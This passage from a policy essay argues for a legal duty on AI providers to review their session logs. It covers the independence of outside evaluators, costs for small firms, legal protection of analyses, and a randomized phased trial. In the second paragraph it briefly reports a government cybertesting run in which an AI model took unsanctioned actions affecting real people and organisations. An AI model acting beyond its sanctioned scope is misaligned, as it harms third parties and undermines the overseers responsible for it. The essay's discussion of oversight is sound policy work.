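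The main weakness is that the company can withdraw its invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no lasting authority and close ties to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free use of the models for the research assessment but no other payment. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, enough time to read about 33,000 transcripts if they had done nothing else.

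Public authorities have lasting powers but often lack staff and expertise, as hospital privacy audits and New York's hiring law have shown. They can acquire expertise, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and published a report on unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. These occurred in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so public bodies can also make mistakes with risky tests.

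A law could combine the two approaches. The authority would choose the evaluators, guarantee their access and receive their full report, while the public would get a redacted version. British financial regulators already have a similar power to appoint outside experts to examine a bank at the bank's expense. Such a law would also supply what Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges is missing: standards for what embedded evaluators can see and how they report, and a settled way to pay them.

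Sharing raw records creates security risks. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. Evaluators should therefore work on the company's systems where possible instead of taking copies away.

### Objections to a review duty

Small firms would find some of these duties expensive, but reading the records need not cost much. A provider with 10,000 sessions a quarter, 1% of them flagged, would have to read about 400 sessions, which takes 13 hours. The European Commission used a rate of €29.40 an hour to estimate the cost of the GDPR register. At that rate, the reading would cost about €390 a quarter. Screening software and repairs would cost extra, and skilled reviewers earn more. Legislators can simplify the documents small firms must write, as the EU has done, and still require those firms to look for harm.

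Companies also worry that detailed records will be used against them in court. The concern is reasonable, since some New York employers paid for bias audits and then chose not to publish them. One answer is to protect analysis but not facts. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain analyses of medical errors from use in lawsuits, but not the patient's original medical record. An AI law could similarly protect a reviewer's written analysis while leaving the logs available to courts. Some victims would lose useful evidence, and reviewers might still not be candid.

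A review quota could become another checklist, as Ontario's surgical reports may have done. A reviewer could click through 3,000 sessions in two hours, spending 2.4 seconds on each. Viewing times would reveal this, and planted faults would show whether slower reviewers were paying attention. Neither check can ensure good judgement, so the rule should let the officer choose the remedy and require only a decision with reasons.

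Some critics would rather spend the money on testing or rely on liability. They are often right about faults that a company can foresee. For example, a company can find bias in a hiring program before it harms real applicants by submitting thousands of applications that are identical except for men's and women's names. But tests before launch miss faults that appear only with real users or after a later update, and somebody still has to read the test logs. Liability works best when victims know what happened and can prove it, and the rejected job applicant would need the log to do either. No study in the earlier sections compares these uses of the same money, so a review duty should start with systems whose faults are hard to foresee and hard for victims to notice.

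### A phased start that measures results

Legislators could find out whether the review duty works by choosing at random which providers must comply first. The introduction would have three stages:

1. For six months, every provider keeps logs while the authority tests all the systems to establish how often they fail.
2. For the next 18 months, a randomly chosen half of the providers must also review their logs and respond to faults. The authority makes unannounced visits to a random half of each group.
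3. The authority repeats its tests, publishes the results, and extends, changes or ends the review duty.

The visits would let researchers separate the effect of a duty to review from the effect of outside inspection. The first studies of Sarbanes-Oxley could not separate the effect of managers' assessments from that of auditors' opinions.

The authority should measure harm with its own tests, such as fictional job applications whose correct result it already knows, rather than counts from providers' logs.

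If 10% of systems had a serious fault and the review duty halved that share, the trial would need about 430 systems per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the duty reduced the share only to 7%, the trial would need about 1,350 per group. Measuring each system's error rate, instead of only whether it has a serious fault, could reduce these numbers.

Some providers would bear the costs earlier than their competitors, but that already happens when a law applies to large companies first. Unlike that approach, a lottery should produce two similar groups. Providers in the later group might start reviewing early, which would make the duty look less effective than it is.

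European authorities could run a simpler trial without changing the law. When most of the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, they could use a lottery to choose which providers to inspect first, as the US workplace safety agency did with dangerous workplaces. They should repeat the measurements after about six years, because the benefits of the pollution-planning laws were no longer detectable by then.
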